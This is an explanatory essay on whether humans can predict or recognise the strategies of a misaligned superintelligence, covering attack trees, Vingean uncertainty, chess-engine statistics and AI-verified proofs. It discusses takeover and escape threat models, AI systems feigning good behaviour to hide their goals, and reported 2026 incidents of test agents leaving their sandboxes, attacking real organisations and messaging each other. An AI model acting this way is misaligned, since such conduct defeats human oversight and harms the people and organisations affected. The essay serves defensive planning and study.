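# Can Defenders Foresee the Strategies of a Smarter Adversary?

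## What defenders are trying to predict

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and research. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Some researchers and engineers want to prepare defences against a misaligned superintelligence before anyone builds one. To do so, they need some idea of what it would try, but they disagree about how much of this people can predict when the system is more intelligent than they are.

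### How defence planning normally works

Defenders usually start planning by listing attack routes, the ways an adversary could reach its goal. They estimate how likely or how damaging each one is, then spend money on blocking the worst. Computer security people call this threat modelling. The draft *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, classes it as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence. The defender's stated assumptions about what the adversary wants, knows and can do make up the threat model.

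Bruce Schneier's well-known *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, at the root of a diagram. The branches are ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Some branches split again. The planner assigns a cost to each end point and works back to the root, adding the costs where the attacker needs several steps together and taking the lowest where any one option will do. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If paying that person more raised the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of getting into the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him.

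Engineers who study accidents work in much the same way. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They write risk as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The method does not need a historical record. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes how US law requires insurers to evaluate hypothetical terrorist attacks of kinds that have never occurred and project the losses.

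Regulators have applied the scheme to AI. In July 2025 the European Union released a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company with one of the most advanced models identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which covers misaligned systems. Companies also write their own scenarios. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta develops threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome on its list, and xAI breaks the process of using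 AI to design a biological or chemical weapon into five concrete steps.

### Why a misaligned superintelligence strains the method

The people who developed these methods knew that a list can have gaps. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else, who may think of more attacks, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He admits that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of a nuclear reactor study who worried only about the scenarios nobody had thought of, not the ones on the list. They grant that the critic had a point and add a residual category called "other", to which somebody then has to assign a probability.

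That may be good enough for a reactor, because a pipe's failure does not depend on what the engineers left out of their analysis. An intelligent adversary, however, looks for omissions. An unlisted route is one that is on no defender's list because nobody has thought of it. Suppose that the listed routes in an attack tree cost c₁ to c_N and that the cheapest unlisted route costs u. The planner computes the smallest of c₁ to c_N, but the attacker's cost is the smallest of c₁ to c_N and u, which can be lower than the planner's figure but never higher. So even if every estimate on the list is right, the planner has found only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest successful attack, and a defender wants a lower bound.

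Defenders can overlook a human attacker's options too, but if they brainstorm for long enough, they will probably think of most of what another human would think of. That assumption looks much weaker when the attacker is far more capable than they are. Their estimates of how feasible each attack is also become less reliable. Schneier says that an attack tree is only useful together with knowledge of the attacker. Organised criminals will risk jail, terrorists may be willing to die, and bored graduate students do not usually go in for bribery and blackmail. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a superintelligence, so a planner who marks a route "impossible" or "too expensive" is judging how difficult or expensive it would be for people.

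Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that if designers rule out individual strategies, a powerful enough planner will move to the nearest one they left open.

People who assess present-day AI already face milder forms of these difficulties. *Dark Speculation* argues that nobody can list even all the relevant events for frontier AI, whereas in finance and public health, history or theory reveals at least part of what can go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists identifying unknown risks as an unsolved problem, because existing techniques capture them poorly, and adds that there is very little evidence on how well safeguards work.

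The question matters most for defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, a programme that grew out of a late-2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes the aim as speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power widely, so that people can be safe without assuming that good actors, human or AI, are in charge. Its followers have to choose which defences to build, and defences against known attacks achieve much less if the adversary can use an unknown one.

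### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

The seriousness of the gap depends on the domain of the contest. A domain is the setting in which an agent acts, including its rules and possible actions, such as a chessboard, a computer network or the physical world. A rich domain is too large and irregular for us to search for the best strategies, and its known rules don't let us easily rule out outcomes. Whether a domain is rich depends on who is searching it.

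Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), one of the earliest writers on the alignment of advanced AI, uses games in *Cognitive uncontainability* to show the difference this makes. Tic-tac-toe is a very poor domain. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, many of them mirror images of each other. A person who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even a superior mind can do no better than draw against them.

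A novice playing chess against a strong engine cannot imagine everything the engine might do. This is an example of weak cognitive uncontainability, in which we cannot imagine all of an agent's strategies but could recognise a good one if someone showed it to us. (The original texts call it simply "cognitive uncontainability".) The novice knows the rules, so a teacher could play out the engine's winning line, try each defence in turn, and show that they all end in checkmate. Outside the game, the same engine is easily containable, because the novice can be quite sure that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

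The novice also cannot say which move the engine will play next. Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the general claim that, where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do, since otherwise it could play just as well itself. The novice can still be very confident of losing. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being less sure of a smarter agent's next action and more sure of the result it will achieve. Yudkowsky points out that a program less competent than a human overall can also be hard to foresee if it searches among options that humans handle badly.

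Chess has fixed rules that both sides know, but nobody knows all the rules of the real world. An agent can therefore be strongly cognitively uncontainable, meaning that it uses facts we don't know, so we would not expect its strategy to work even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky compares us to people of the eleventh century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner.

Every smaller domain is also part of the real world. Tic-tac-toe against a person allows more strategies than tic-tac-toe on paper, because the person might take a bribe or lose concentration. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the novice's confidence about the chess engine depends on the engine considering only chess moves. A superintelligence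 playing chess might not have that limitation, and the rules of chess would not impose it.

### Four separate questions

Several kinds of foresight are easy to confuse. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, for example, gives "unpredictability" and "cognitive uncontainability" as two names for the same thing. At least four questions should be kept separate, and their answers differ across the three cases.

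| Question | Tic-tac-toe on paper, against a human who plays perfectly | Novice against a chess engine | Humanity against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict its next action? | Not always, as several moves may be equally good | No | No, if Vinge's principle holds |
| Can we list its strategies? | Yes | No | Probably not all of them |
| Can we recognise a strategy when someone shows it to us? | Yes | Yes, if someone plays it out | Disputed |
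| Can we bound the outcome? | Yes: a draw at worst | Yes: one lost game at worst | Disputed |

A defender who can't predict an adversary's next action may still be safe. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe player may not know whether the opponent will open in the centre or in a corner, but won't lose either way.

Bounding the outcome is also different from listing strategies. A bound is a limit on what can happen, whichever strategy the adversary chooses. A complete list of strategies with the correct outcome of each would give defenders a bound, but they can sometimes find one without a list. For example, someone who knows only the rules of chess can work out that a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, however well the opponent plays.

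Defenders need to recognize dangerous plans if they hope to inspect an AI's proposals before approving them, or to catch an attack while it is still in preparation, and this is hard when a plan looks harmless or pointless. The Arbital entry adds that where we do not know all the rules, we may also be unable to put a low ceiling on how far the agent could succeed, so defenders who cannot recognize a dangerous plan will often be unable to limit its possible success either. But they can sometimes rule out an outcome without understanding the plan. The entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, which we have good reason to think even an arbitrarily smart agent could not do. A chemist who cannot follow a recipe for doing it can still be confident that the recipe will fail.

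A bound also has to be tight enough to be useful. Losing one game is a tolerable worst case because only a game is at stake. As far as anyone knows, no attack can travel faster than light, but that bound is too loose to protect a city.

### Where the positions differ

The main positions differ mostly over which of these questions is decisive. For Yudkowsky and others who start from Vinge's principle, it is listing, because the adversary can pick a route that less capable planners left out. A stronger version of this view concerns recognition, and holds that some winning plans would rest on facts we lack, so we would not recognise them as winning even if we saw them. One group of critics focuses instead on the bound, arguing that physics, missing information and computational difficulty limit every adversary. As the venture firm Pebblebed puts it on its blog, "the intractability results don't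 care how smart they are." Advocates of the security mindset also want a bound, but expect to have to build it in by designing the system so that its safety rests on few, explicit assumptions. They contrast this with ordinary paranoia, the habit of thinking up attacks and adding a countermeasure for each. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin replies to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. He accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives, but denies that it wins easily. He argues that if other parties roughly keep pace with the leading AI, broad defences against the attacks we can name could make even a partial failure likely enough to deter it from trying.

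## The case that a smarter adversary's plans cannot be predicted

### From a rejected story to a principle

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write science fiction full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. His second published story, which appeared in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee given human-level intelligence by surgery, as Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!* recounts. Vinge never wrote the "important" sequel, which would have been about the first human to receive such a boost. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces Vinge's account, which says that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

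Fiction writers can spend a month on a plan that a character comes up with in a second, or simply declare that the plan works, but they can't write down a better plan than they can find themselves.

Vinge went on to make a much broader claim about history. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes a 1993 paper in which Vinge described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* sets out the narrower principle that Yudkowsky later named after Vinge, which concerns only an agent's exact moves. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

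### The argument from Deep Blue

The usual argument that a smarter adversary's plans cannot be predicted is about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) records that Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and do as well against Kasparov as Deep Blue did. You can't play that well, so there must be positions where you can't predict its move. The same is true of the people who built it. The LessWrong wiki's *Vingean reflection*, which Yudkowsky edited in 2016, points out that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov. They knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be effective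 at it.

The argument is valid, but both of its premises need conditions. Predictions only help you play if you can make them before your clock runs out. There must also be a real gap in skill, which rules out tic-tac-toe. Outside games, someone who foresaw a superintelligence's plan might lack the speed or equipment to carry it out, but they could still write it down. The argument therefore applies to planning even where it doesn't apply to execution.

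### Why an unexpected move is bad news

*Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes," which he later called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital illustrates it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you are bad at chess. If there are always twenty legal moves and you give each of them 5%, Deep Blue will play exactly one in twenty of the moves you rated at 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any given turn, you have the same expectations about where the two players will move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

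Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose your opponent could give up its queen for no visible return. You think there is a 4% chance that this is a brilliant move for reasons you have missed, and a 96% chance that it is a blunder. You also think Deep Blue would play it 95% of the time if it were brilliant and 1% of the time if it were a blunder. The overall probability you assign to Deep Blue playing it is then 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 5%. If Deep Blue does play it, the probability that the move is brilliant rises from 4% to about 80%, and you should expect to do worse than you thought. RandomBlue also gives up its queen about 5% of the time, but it does so whether or not the move is good. If RandomBlue plays it, your estimate stays at 4%, so you have probably won a queen.

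You can hold these different expectations only because your computing power is limited. An observer who could work out every line of play to the end would know whether the sacrifice was sound without needing to know who made it.

How alarmed you should be also depends on how much you trust the player's competence. If Deep Blue made this kind of blunder 10% of the time instead of 1%, the probability that its sacrifice was brilliant would be only 28%. A defender who sees an AI system do something strange has the same problem, because the action could be an error or, like AlphaGo's move 37, a strong move that people don't yet understand.

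Confidence about the result also requires a wide gap in skill. Deep Blue and Kasparov were close enough in 1996 and 1997 that nobody could reasonably have been certain who would win, and Kasparov's 2003 match against another program, Deep Junior, ended 3–3. The gap is now so much wider that few people would bet on the human. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) puts world championship level at an Elo rating of about 2800 and the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544. A player rated d points below the opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, which is about 0.014 for a gap of 744 points. The comparison is rough, because engines' ratings come mainly from games against other engines.

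### How much a weaker player can predict

The argument rules out only perfect prediction. Someone could foresee nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves and still lose because of the tenth. This leaves open how much people can foresee.

Chess statisticians have measured something close to this by counting how often a player makes the move that a strong engine lists first, which the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3* call the T1-match. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) used a statistical model to project this rate in positions from tournaments between engines or between humans assisted by engines. The projections ranged from 48% to 55% for a player rated 2500, roughly a grandmaster, and from 57% to 66% for one rated 3050.

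In a comment under a reprint of the New York Times' *Chess Players Whose Moves Most Matched Computers* (2012), Regan listed the highest rates of agreement with an engine that he had found in world championship matches, all between 60.0% and 63.4%. Hou Yifan had the highest rate, in 2011. Emanuel Lasker matched the engine on 60.8% of his moves in 1907, decades before chess programs existed. Amateurs agree with engines less often. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that one version of the engine Leela matched 40% of human moves, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

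These rates are only a rough guide to how predictable a stronger player is. The players were looking for a good move of their own, and someone trying to guess the engine's move might do better. Many of the moves that matched the engine's were also easy to find. Regan works on the principle that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when the next one is much worse. In 2006 Veselin Topalov's team accused his opponent Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because Kramnik had matched an engine on more than 80% of his moves in one game. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Regan confirmed the figure but found that Kramnik's rate was quite normal once he left out the forced moves. Many mismatches are also harmless, because two moves can be equally good. For their main set of human games, Regan and colleagues ran the engines at settings worth a rating of about 2700, so some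 of the disagreement was between players and engines of similar strength.

A player who can predict most of an engine's moves is still very unlikely to predict a whole game. If a player matches 60% of the engine's moves and each match is independent of the others, the chance of matching forty in a row is 0.6⁴⁰, or about 1 in 750 million. At 90%, the chance is about 1 in 68.

Real moves aren't independent, and Regan corrects his statistics for this. Here the correction could raise or lower the chance of a perfect match. If twenty of the forty moves were forced and the player matched only 20% of the others, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of a perfect match would fall to about 1 in 95 trillion. But some games consist almost entirely of forced or obvious moves, and strong players can match the engine on every move of those games. ChessBase (2022) checked the games of that year's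 Sinquefield Cup and found a 100% match for Wesley So in one game and 37% for Magnus Carlsen in another. Its tool skipped opening theory and counted a move as a match if any of several engines preferred it, which makes high scores easier to get.

A player can agree with the engine only slightly less often than an opponent does and still lose heavily. In the projections by Regan and colleagues, a player rated 2500 agrees with the engine only about ten percentage points less often than one rated 3050. Yet by the rating formula, the weaker player would score only about 4% of the points in a match between them. So a defender might correctly foresee most of an adversary's steps and still lose because of the few they missed.

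### Legal moves, good plans and time

A chess novice playing against an engine can list every legal move the engine could make next, since positions rarely have more than fifty. But the list helps little in finding the engine's plan. With twenty options at each turn, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten moves, and the novice cannot tell from the list which ones are good.

Some defenders might put a dangerous AI in a similar position by letting it only send short text messages. They could in principle list every possible message and still not know which one would persuade an employee to let it out. If the AI can act in other ways, they don't even have a list of its options, and some strategies may depend on facts that nobody has discovered.

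A reader commenting under the Arbital entry asks whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its calculations by hand. With unlimited time we could, as long as the program involves no chance and we know everything that goes into it. But if an engine examines a million positions before it moves and a person needs a minute for each, that person would have to work day and night for almost two years to predict one move. The principle therefore depends on limits of time, as the reader suspected.

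Arbital partly allows for this by saying that the designer of a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". A defender with a second computer and a copy of the program could get the next move without understanding the reason for it. To do this with a superintelligence, defenders would have to run a second superintelligence on the same inputs, faster than the first. They would then have to contain the copy too, and understand what it did.

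### Unpredictable to whom?

If the principle depends on time and computing power, unpredictability depends on more than the adversary. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explores this in *Vingean agency*. He imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. Bob can't predict what Alice will do, but he expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can only reason from her goals. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He has little need to model her beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything.

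Demski calls this Vingean agency, and notes that it disappears if Bob becomes smarter than Alice and can calculate what she will do. To Demski, ants have very little of it, because he understands how they find the food in his house. He still usually thinks of them as simply finding the food, because that takes less effort.

One commenter was not troubled that this kind of agency disappears. If you could compute the motion of every molecule, you could predict the rise of a helium balloon without the concept of density, but that doesn't make density a bad concept. Another commenter connected the idea to a mathematical definition of agency that accounts for the computation required. Under that definition, a system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power and like a predictable mechanism to one with plenty.

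For defenders, the useful part of Demski's analysis is the middle of the spectrum, where Alice and Bob each know some things the other doesn't. Bob can then foresee some of Alice's mistakes by keeping track of what she believes. A superintelligence could be in Alice's position with respect to anything its opponents keep secret from it, but it might work out the secret from evidence they overlooked.

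### Yampolskiy's stronger claims

Yampolskiy presents unpredictability as an impossibility result. His proof has the same structure as the Deep Blue argument: if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. He claims to rule out predicting its specific actions "precisely and consistently", even when we know its final goals, but accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. Read this way, his result is about as strong as Vinge's principle and needs the same condition about time.

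Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, but the proof doesn't show this. A chess engine is unpredictable to a novice too, yet it is harmless. To conclude that unpredictable actions make danger unavoidable, Yampolskiy would have to show separately that no bound on the outcome can hold.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science implying that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will produce a particular output. But this applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and people can still prove things about a particular program, especially if its designers wrote it to make that easier. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, but mentions a reply by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that such systems can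 be predictable at a coarse level even when their details aren't.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. The chess figures give this only mixed support. In Regan's work, higher-rated players' moves match an engine's more often, but Leela matched amateurs' moves equally often across a range of 800 rating points. Match rates are a crude measure of surprise, however.

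### What a defender can still predict

Yampolskiy's paper also quotes two replies to Vinge's broader claim that the future after superintelligence is unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we could predict some things with reasonable confidence, such as expansion into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that economic reasoning should let us predict some of the behaviour of competing agents. Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least rule out some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics.

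Bostrom also suggested that we could learn what a superintelligence would aim for by asking what its creators value. This works for Deep Blue, whose programmers designed it to win, but by definition it doesn't work for a misaligned system. Arbital describes another method, which is to find a compact description of what the agent's past actions have brought about, infer that this was a goal, and expect the agent to keep pursuing it. That is reasonable if the agent has always acted on its real goals, but if it has been behaving well to avoid suspicion, an observer will infer the wrong goals.

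Defenders may find intermediate goals easier to predict. In a thought experiment on Arbital, we find a giant alien machine. We might not know what it was for, but if we saw superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to share many intermediate ones. Energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, and an agent can't achieve much once it has been switched off. Yampolskiy, despite his pessimism, agrees that sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. Defenders can therefore expect a misaligned superintelligence to try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and can watch for both, without knowing what methods it will use.

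The principle also allows a prediction about who will win. The more capable side probably will, if its advantage is large and the contest, unlike a fair coin toss, depends enough on skill.

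## The case that some plans would not be recognised even if shown

A chess novice can understand an engine's winning line once a teacher plays it out. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a reviewer could see every step of some plans and still not understand how they would work, because they rely on facts about the world that the reviewer does not know. If he is right, defenders who inspect an AI's plans before approving them could read a dangerous one and conclude that it would do nothing.

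### The air conditioner

An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a closed loop. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, which heats it, and a coil outside the house lets that heat escape until the gas turns to liquid. The liquid then goes through a narrow valve into a pipe at lower pressure, where it evaporates, becomes cold and absorbs heat from the room.

Suppose a clever person in the eleventh century wants a cooler house and is given the exact blueprint for an air conditioner. They understand the problem and can suggest solutions, such as Yudkowsky's example of running river water over surfaces in the house. But they don't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure, or that electricity could drive a compressor. They see a sealed tube with nothing cold in it. Even if they had drawn the same blueprint by luck, they would not expect it to work.

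The machine is unlikely to work given only what the observer knows, but likely to work given the missing facts as well. Defenders who block every plan that seems too likely to cause harm would let a harmful plan of this kind through, because they too would be judging it without the missing facts.

The claim is only about recognition in advance. The eleventh-century observer would feel the cold air if they ran the machine, and a patient visitor could teach them about pressure and temperature before they saw it run. A defender can't count on either, because a trial run of an attack may be the attack, and an adversary has no reason to explain its plan honestly. Yudkowsky also asks whether a superintelligence might have strategies that we couldn't understand even after seeing them work, as a chimpanzee can't understand an air conditioner, but he leaves the question open, and the strong claim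 doesn't depend on the answer.

### How much of the world we understand

One argument that defenders would not recognise some plans is that we understand some domains badly. Human psychology is very complicated, and past ways of exploiting it have often been surprising, so there are probably more to discover. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, an online essay, points to feats by ordinary humans that look impossible. An FBI negotiator talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by phone, and the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán ran his empire from prison. Commenters replied that surrender was probably in the robbers' own interest, and that Guzmán had money for bribes and a brother outside who ran the business. Because these explanations rely only on familiar facts, the feats are poor evidence that persuasion has undiscovered rules, though they may show that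 people underestimate what a skilled persuader can do.

The other argument generalises from history. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and each earlier century that thought it knew all the rules was wrong. Yudkowsky asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

Future physics will probably leave most predictions of our best-tested theories almost unchanged, as relativity did with Newton's predictions for slow objects of ordinary size. But a superintelligence might keep to laws we already know and use a consequence that nobody has worked out, perhaps in the immune system or in the behaviour of a new material. The air conditioner, for example, uses the behaviour of gases at everyday pressures, which people could have discovered much earlier than they did. Knowing the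 fundamental laws helps much less against such a plan.

The arguments on the other side also start from what we know. We understand chemistry well enough to rule out a chemical recipe for turning lead into gold, because chemical reactions do not change atomic nuclei, and lead and gold nuclei have different numbers of protons. The case for wider physical limits is a separate matter, but this example shows that an agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain and fully containable in another.

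The second counterargument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems old and large enough for other civilisations to have spread through it, yet we see no sign of them. Their absence would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, which is a reason to doubt that such physics exists. Yudkowsky calls this weak evidence. There may be no other civilisations, and the paradox only bears on powers whose use we would notice across interstellar distances, so a defender can learn almost nothing from it about what an agent could do to the people on one planet.

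### A probability of one in three

Yudkowsky holds that almost all real-world problems are rich domains, or could be for all we know, because most things are entangled with many others. Besides the bribed tic-tac-toe opponent, he imagines a chess player who drugs their opponent, moves pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotages the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

Because "almost all" and "could be" are vague, he restates the thesis with a number. He says we should assign a probability of at least one in three to being unable to cognitively contain a superintelligence, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether statements can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory.

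He doesn't derive the figure from data or a model. It makes the thesis definite enough to dispute, and because it is a minimum, someone who thinks the true probability is 95% can accept it too. His chess examples support it only indirectly. They show that the real game has many more options than the rules of chess allow, but a person thought of every one of them. Extending this to options nobody has thought of requires assuming that a better mind would keep adding to the list, which is plausible but is also the point in dispute. The figure also covers both the weak and strong kinds of cognitive uncontainability, and the probability of the strong kind could be much lower. Yudkowsky also asks whether, under the best conditions, anyone could be more like 20% or 80% sure of having contained an AI in a sealed computer.

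Even a defender who accepts a one-in-three chance that people can't imagine all the adversary's strategies still needs to estimate how well the defences would work against strategies their designers didn't have in mind. Suppose the defences have a 90% chance of holding if people can imagine all the strategies. If they have a 10% chance of holding when people can't, the overall chance is about 63%. If they have an 80% chance in that case, the overall chance is about 87%.

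### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book. The book applies Vingean uncertainty to a conflict with a superintelligence, predicting the outcome without claiming to know the method. It includes a detailed story of how an AI might defeat humanity, which they offer as an illustration, expecting real events to go differently.

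*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers the conflict itself in a chapter titled "We'd Lose". According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, the chapter addresses the objections that an AI is stuck inside a computer and that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. The air conditioner example suggests why the second objection doesn't settle the matter, since an eleventh-century observer would have been wrong about the machine even though it broke no law of nature.

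Showing that one scenario would fail rules out only one route, which the book never claimed the AI would take. To refute the conclusion, a critic needs a limit that also applies to routes nobody has described, or a reason to think that the gap in ability won't be large enough. But the scenarios give the conclusion little support either, because a story that readers can follow and find convincing is, by definition, about a plan they can recognise. The book's conclusion could still be true without the strong claim, since an adversary might win by familiar means.

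### Surprises that people understood afterwards

Machines have found solutions that relied on things their designers had not considered. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. He tested random configurations on the real chip and bred from the best for thousands of generations. The resulting circuit worked, but some of its parts affected the output despite having no wired path to it. The circuit used physical properties of that chip which digital designers normally ignore. Some years later Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but got a circuit that instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

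Joel Lehman and colleagues later collected many such anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution. In one, a researcher selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk or run, but got tall ones that fell over instead.

Thompson's circuit fits the definition of a strongly unrecognisable plan in a small way, because an engineer who saw only the wiring diagram would not have expected it to work. However, evolution found it by trial and error, without any intelligence, and Yudkowsky himself says that most anecdotes of this kind can be explained without superior ability. The missing facts concerned one piece of hardware, which researchers could study to explain much of what the circuit did.

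AI agents produced more serious surprises in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went outside the intended test setting and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them took part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

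People could understand these events afterwards. METR's investigators worked out what the agents had done and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. As far as the public accounts show, a security expert shown the plan beforehand would have recognised it as an attack. The cases therefore support the weak claim that people fail to imagine what a capable agent will do, but not the strong claim that they would fail to recognise its plan even if shown it. They also show that an attack people are able to understand can succeed before anyone does. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

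Nobody has reported an unintelligible incident, but this is only weak evidence against the strong claim. Today's agents are not superintelligent, and people would be less likely to notice and report an incident they couldn't recognise as one.

### Checking can be easier than finding

The main reply to the strong claim is that defenders don't need to find a plan, or even understand it, if they can check it. For example, two large primes can be extremely hard to find from their product, but they are easy to check by multiplying them. Mathematics written by AI is now a much more striking example.

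On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and gave no readable version. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it.

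Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, matches their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked about any such code. He asked whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking. On the first question, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed. To guard against a kernel bug, the communities ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran the checkers on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

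Within a week a team at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked that version with several tools and found no errors. The computer verification is therefore about as strong as it could be, but human understanding is far behind. Rubinstein's account of the ideas runs to 265 pages and is still incomplete, and Alpöge admits he doesn't yet follow every argument. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Buzzard says mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is".

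People can quickly recognise success without understanding how an AI achieved it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the famous problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. By the company's account in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and putting it into the proof-checking language Lean and verifying it took another 17.

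### Where no formal test exists

Checking works this well only for the formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof released with it. Mathematicians believe the written proof is also correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but the Lean check can't establish this. A defender who receives a verified plan with a plain-English explanation has the same problem, because the explanation may describe something other than what the computer checked.

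Experts have to check a proof themselves if it has no formal version. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Experts can catch mistakes like these, but they were reading arguments in a field whose rules they know.

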